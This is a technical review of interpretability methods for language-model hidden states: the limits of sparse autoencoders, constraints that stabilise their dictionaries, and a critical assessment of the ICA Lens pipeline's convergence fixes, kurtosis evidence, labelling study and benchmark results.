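### How much an autoencoder can recover

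*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified autoencoder with no bias or sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights, and assumes that the true features are active independently. If the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss. Even with that dictionary, the codes can be far from the features' true strengths.

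For example, when three atoms lie at 120 degrees to one another and have true strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). Cui and colleagues call this kind of underestimate feature shrinking, or feature vanishing when a strength falls to zero.

Part of the error is unavoidable because strengths of (0.4, 0.2, 0) give the same hidden state. A good sparse coding method would return those strengths, so the rest of the error comes from the one-step encoder.

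Cui and colleagues proved that the autoencoder recovers all the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where at most one feature is active at a time. If the dictionary also has exactly as many atoms as there are features, this solution is unique except for order. Hidden states usually need many active atoms, so this guarantee does not apply to the dictionaries in the experiments above, most of which also have biases and separate encoder weights.

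### Constraints meant to stabilise dictionaries

Some researchers try to make runs agree by limiting the dictionaries that an autoencoder can learn, for example by fixing the order of the atoms. Matryoshka autoencoders train several nested groups of atoms, so the first group must reconstruct the data reasonably well without the rest. Wang and colleagues extended this to every atom, so the first must be useful alone, then the first two together, and so on.

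With non-negative codes and a spark above 2k, the method provably determines the order of the atoms as well as their directions. On artificial data, it raised the average cosine with the true atoms to 0.81, from 0.48 for an ordinary autoencoder. On Gemma 2 2B, only the earliest atoms were more stable than in Matryoshka autoencoders, and average stability across all 4,096 atoms was lower. This is not surprising, since order was never the main difficulty and the Hungarian algorithm already corrects for it.

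Another constraint pushes atoms towards right angles with each other. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) penalised the squared inner products between atoms, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around the resulting autoencoder, aiming to change one concept without disturbing others. When they replaced the atom for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in an arithmetic problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer. Lower inner products also make sparse codes easier to identify. But if a model represents "dog" and "cat" with similar directions, a strong penalty will push the atoms away from those directions. Because the model could adapt to the dictionary in this experiment, the result is weak evidence about the features it had before fine-tuning.

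Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require each atom to be a weighted average of data points. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made the atoms more stable, though Song and colleagues warn that it may limit what the dictionary can represent. In 2024, Marks and colleagues trained two autoencoders together with an objective that rewarded similar atoms. Because of that objective, agreement between the two autoencoders is not evidence that their atoms are correct.

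## ICA fitted to language-model activations, 2026

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han argue that researchers abandoned ICA too early. Earlier studies of language models fitted it with general-purpose software that works poorly on hidden states, and they lacked good tools for inspecting the components. ICA Lens is a FastICA pipeline for GPUs with an interactive browser for the results. Liu and Han applied it to the token embeddings and residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

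The main attraction of ICA Lens is that it needs little data and computation. It uses one million hidden states per layer, taken from random positions in Pile-10k, a small public text collection. Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder, and its total computation exceeded a fifth of what it took to train GPT-3. Liu and Han see ICA Lens as a quick first look that can show where a large dictionary would be worth training, not as a replacement for autoencoders.

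### Why plain FastICA stalls

Residual streams cause trouble both in whitening and in the search for components that follows.

A few tokens have hidden states with far larger norms than the rest. A state with 100 times the usual norm contributes 10,000 times as much to the covariance, so a handful of tokens can determine how whitening stretches the space.

The usual stopping rule is also strict, because it requires every component's vector to turn by less than about 0.8 degrees in the latest update. If each of 768 components independently had a 1% chance of exceeding that limit, a fit would pass only about once in 2,000 tries. Some components may never settle because part of the hidden state is nearly Gaussian, so ICA has no preferred axes to find there.

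Liu and Han made three changes:

1. Divide each hidden state by its length before whitening (row normalisation).
2. If the strict rule fails, accept the layer when 95% of its components have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
3. If that fails too, halve the number of components and fit again.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed at full size, before any refitting with fewer components.

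| Tokens used | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Normalised, 95% rule as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

With a million tokens, the first two changes raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations by 21.5%.

However, acceptance shows only that the algorithm converged. Under the strict rule, normalised data passed most often with 1,000 tokens, which is far too few for 768 dimensions. With so few, a single data point could add about 590 to the kurtosis, even in Gaussian noise.

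The table therefore doesn't show that bad fitting made ICA look weak in 2023. Liu and Han could test this by comparing the interpretability of accepted and rejected fits, or by repeating the 2023 comparison with the new pipeline, but they report neither. The 2023 baseline also used about four times as many hidden states as ICA Lens does.

Row normalisation, which divides each hidden state by its length, helps convergence and also stops a few very long hidden states from raising the kurtosis of every direction. The network similarly normalises the residual stream before each block. However, normalisation makes each feature's measured strength depend on the other active features. A feature of strength 1 is measured as 1 when it is alone, but as 0.71 when a perpendicular feature of equal strength is also active. This matters less when many features are active, because the total length then varies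 less.

Refitting with fewer components normally keeps only the directions of greatest variance, so it can lose features with little variance. Such refitting seems to have been common in Gemma, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Of the 47 residual-stream components in a random sample, none has an index above 890. In 17 of the 21 layers represented, every index is below 576, a quarter of 2,304. Most of these 17 layers probably passed only when refitted with 576 components.

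### Reading and writing a component

ICA Lens produces two matrices for each layer. If K is the whitening matrix and W the rotation that FastICA finds, the reading map is

R = WK

and multiplying a centred, normalised hidden state by R gives the component scores. The writing map D is the pseudoinverse of R, which is the ordinary inverse if there are as many components as dimensions. Column j of D is the direction in which the hidden state changes when the score of component j changes and the other scores stay the same.

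In the first section's example with features at 0 and 60 degrees, the reading directions are (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15), and the writing directions are the features themselves, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). To remove the first feature from the hidden state (1, 0), we subtract its score times its writing direction, which leaves zero. Using the reading direction instead would leave (0, 0.58) and give the second component a score of 0.67, although its feature was not active.

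Liu and Han use the reading map to find examples and label components, and the writing map to intervene and to compare components with autoencoder atoms.

### What high kurtosis can show

Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis along three kinds of direction. Random directions were close to Gaussian, autoencoder atoms had heavier tails, and ICA's reading directions had the heaviest tails in all three models. This confirms that the fit achieved its objective, but not that the components are features. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so on the data used for fitting it would find directions less Gaussian than random ones even if those data were noise.

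The comparison was also unfair to the autoencoders, because it used their decoder atoms, which are writing directions, and left out their encoders, which produce their readings. If the two oblique features above are sparse, each with a kurtosis of 57, projecting onto the first feature's reading direction gives the full 57, but projecting onto its writing direction gives only 39, because that projection picks up part of the second feature.

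Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because in high dimensions projections onto them look nearly Gaussian even when every feature is sparse. Randomly rotating the whitened data would be a better control, because it would separate the effect of ICA's rotation from that of whitening. Nelson and colleagues used this control for the microscope images.

The measurements came from the same text collection as the fit, and Liu and Han describe no held-out tokens. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) gives an extreme example of the error this can cause. When the space has enough purely Gaussian dimensions relative to the number of samples, a search for low kurtosis finds a direction with a sample excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, even though its true excess kurtosis is zero.

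Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the GPT-2 results. With a million tokens, a single sample of noise adds only about 0.6 to the kurtosis, and 49 of 50 randomly sampled GPT-2 components scored 3 or more. For Gemma, noise would add 5.3 with all 2,304 components but only 0.3 with 576, so refitting with fewer components also protects against false features. The pipeline's standard log-cosh objective further protects against single extreme tokens.

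A later release lacks part of this protection. According to its model card, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, each of the 26 layers has the full 2,304 components after exactly 50 iterations. The card doesn't report whether the fits converged. By comparison, the normalised GPT-2 fits in the table averaged about 230 iterations per layer at a million tokens. The results for the original components may therefore not apply to the Gemma release.

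Running the same pipeline on Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of the real hidden states would measure the remaining risk directly. Liu and Han report neither this test nor refits from new random starts. They call a component "stable" if it stopped moving in one run, but it might stop somewhere else in another run. Fitting ICA separately to two halves of the documents and matching the components would test both whether they are reproducible and whether they depend on particular texts. ICA takes little enough compute to make this easy.

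Splitting by document matters because tokens from one document are not independent samples. Both Gemma and Qwen have a component for an unusual citation format, and one Qwen component with a kurtosis of 184 seems to respond to a memorised string in code. Such components may arise from a few documents, as happened in the newspaper data that Rohe and Zeng analysed.

### Labelling a random sample

Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 converged components from each model. Expert annotators looked at each component's strongest examples, proposed a label for its dominant side, and tested the label on new sentences, revising it if necessary. A component labelled "after" scored −22.7 on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 on "through" when "through" replaced "after". Another, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 in advice about fighting a dragon but only 0.2 in a similarly worded sentence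 about dinner.

The annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, and could not interpret the other 8. A second expert then wrote new sentences to test the 127 high-confidence labels. The tests supported 121 of these labels and partly supported the other 6.

The sentence tests are stronger evidence than a list of top words, because they could have shown that a label was wrong. But the second expert saw the original labels, and nobody labelled random, PCA or autoencoder directions under the same protocol, so there is no way to tell whether 127 out of 150 is unusually good. The sample also included only components that converged, and those that did not may be harder to interpret.

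The sample does contain a few nearly Gaussian components, which serve as a small accidental control:

| Excess kurtosis | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.5 or more | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

This count, based on the published list of components, fits the idea that near-Gaussian directions have arbitrary axes and are hard to interpret. However, the annotators could see each component's kurtosis in the browser while they worked.

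Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs. They kept only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 strongest with its original sign. Components that needed less text tended to have higher kurtosis (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). Selecting the components with the highest kurtosis would therefore favour those tied to single words.

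The annotators classed 54 of the sampled components as mainly responding to words. Some of these might appear even in an untrained network, since Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders recover word-like features from random transformers. Liu and Han did not run ICA on an untrained network. Components that depend on context are better evidence that the network learned something. One financial component in GPT-2 stayed near zero in a sentence about studying at a library, but in a sentence about a visit to the bank, it was active on "bank" and remained active near "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash".

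### Benchmark comparisons

Liu and Han compared ICA with other methods on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The sparse probing test ranks components by how much their average activity differs between two classes of text, then trains a classifier on the top few. ICA and PCA scores can be negative, so each component supplied two features, one for each sign.

Across the three models, ICA scored about as well as public autoencoders. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a sparse coding method that needs little training. In one layer of Gemma, it also beat Matryoshka autoencoders with reduced dictionaries. The comparison with PCA is the most informative because, when both methods keep every dimension, they preserve the same information, so any difference in their scores comes from the choice of axes.

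Matching the autoencoders on sparse probing is limited evidence of a good dictionary, because poor dictionaries can also score well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Sparse probing scores rose with dictionary quality, but the test soon became too easy to distinguish the autoencoders. With 16 atoms, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between its atoms and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained autoencoders on sparse probing.

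ICA's clearest advantage over the autoencoders was in targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a few components damages the classifier for one class without affecting the others. ICA did better when a small or moderate number of components were removed, but the autoencoders caught up and sometimes overtook it at larger numbers. Liu and Han attribute this to the size of the basis. If ICA keeps all 768 components for GPT-2, it has 1,536 one-sided features, so removing 500 takes out about a third of them, compared with less than 2% of the autoencoder's dictionary.

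Unfortunately, this is one of two tests that Chanin recommends abandoning:

- When Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with 50 atoms removed, the average was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. Two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably different.
- With 50 or more atoms removed, scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer.
- With 10 atoms removed, scores on the artificial data had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the atoms matched the true features.

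Liu and Han acknowledge these concerns and don't rely on this test alone. Chanin studied only autoencoders, so the test may behave differently for ICA. But Liu and Han left PCA out of this comparison, so ICA's better result could come from using a compact basis rather than from ICA's particular axes.

Barez and colleagues cite ICA Lens as showing that ICA can perform about as well as sparse autoencoders. This fairly summarizes the benchmark scores, but they don't establish that the two methods recover the network's features equally well.

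### Partial overlap with autoencoder atoms

For each component, Liu and Han found the autoencoder atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity to its writing direction. Most components had a moderate match. The table gives the lowest, median and highest similarities among the sampled components.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
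| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The three lowest values are no better than chance. The best match would be about 0.15 among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, and about 0.09 among 16,000 in 2,304 dimensions. The nearest atom was also inactive on the component's strongest example in these three cases, but active in the other six.

The median values are well above chance but much lower than the average cosine of 0.80 that Song and colleagues found between TopK autoencoders trained from different seeds. The comparison is rough because those dictionaries came from another model, but it suggests that ICA and autoencoders differ by more than the usual variation between runs. Low overlap can't show which method is wrong, or whether each finds features that the other misses.

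When an ICA component matches an atom, one method can help check the other's label. The public label for one Gemma atom was "positive affirmations and encouragement", but the matching ICA component responded to stories about women. In a test, the atom's activity fit the ICA label better. It was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman's interests, 77.0 when the sentence was about a man, and 40.75 for a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games.

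Liu and Han also observed that ICA components respond more smoothly over neighbouring words, whereas autoencoder atoms often peak on one word. This is partly because ICA scores are linear and rarely exactly zero, while an autoencoder sets most of its code to zero.

### More features than dimensions

Suppose that 768 dimensions contain 3,072 independent features along random directions, and that each feature is zero on 95% of tokens. Projecting activations onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other feature. The others together contribute about four times as much variance as the feature itself, which lowers the kurtosis from 57 to about 2.3. ICA could still detect the feature's direction with enough data, because the kurtosis along a random direction would be only about 0.06.

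ICA could return at most 768 components, a quarter of the number of features, and each would only approximate a feature. Whitening would leave the features' directions random, so they would not be exactly perpendicular, but ICA must keep its components perpendicular in the whitened space. Even if ICA chose 768 real features, this constraint would limit the average cosine between a component and its feature to about 0.85 at best.

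A clear component can indicate a readable direction, but the model may also represent features for which ICA finds no component. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so most words can't have their own component. Some labels in the sample, such as "happy, able" and "heart, liver, lung", may describe several features that share one component.

*Future projects*, on the project's website, lists possible ways around this limit, including overcomplete ICA and separate fits to different text collections. Separate fits could reveal new features, but they could also return new mixtures of features already found. For example, "animal" and "dog" are more strongly correlated in text about pets than in text about farming, so ICA would return different mixtures of the two for each collection. The list also includes testing whether edits through the writing map are stable enough to steer a model outside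 the benchmarks.

### Other uses of ICA

Nobody outside the project seems to have replicated ICA Lens yet. Liu has released further fits, including one for Qwen 3.5 9B and one based on chat data, but these come from the same author and pipeline.

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies ICA to the outputs of neurons in multilayer perceptrons, as brain-imaging researchers do with fMRI signals, to find groups of neurons that are active together. Switching off certain groups, typically containing less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired the models. *FNF* (2026) compares such groups between models to tell whether the models belong to the same family. Both papers group existing neurons instead of looking for new axes in the residual stream, so they don't test Liu and Han's results.

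*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) is closer to the theory described earlier, in which hidden states are linear mixtures of the log probabilities of concepts. It tries to reverse this mixture with a linear map. If two texts differ in only one concept, such as sentiment or politeness, the theory predicts that the difference between their hidden states lies along that concept's direction. Such pairs could provide the outside check that kurtosis can't, because researchers choose the concept before looking at the components.
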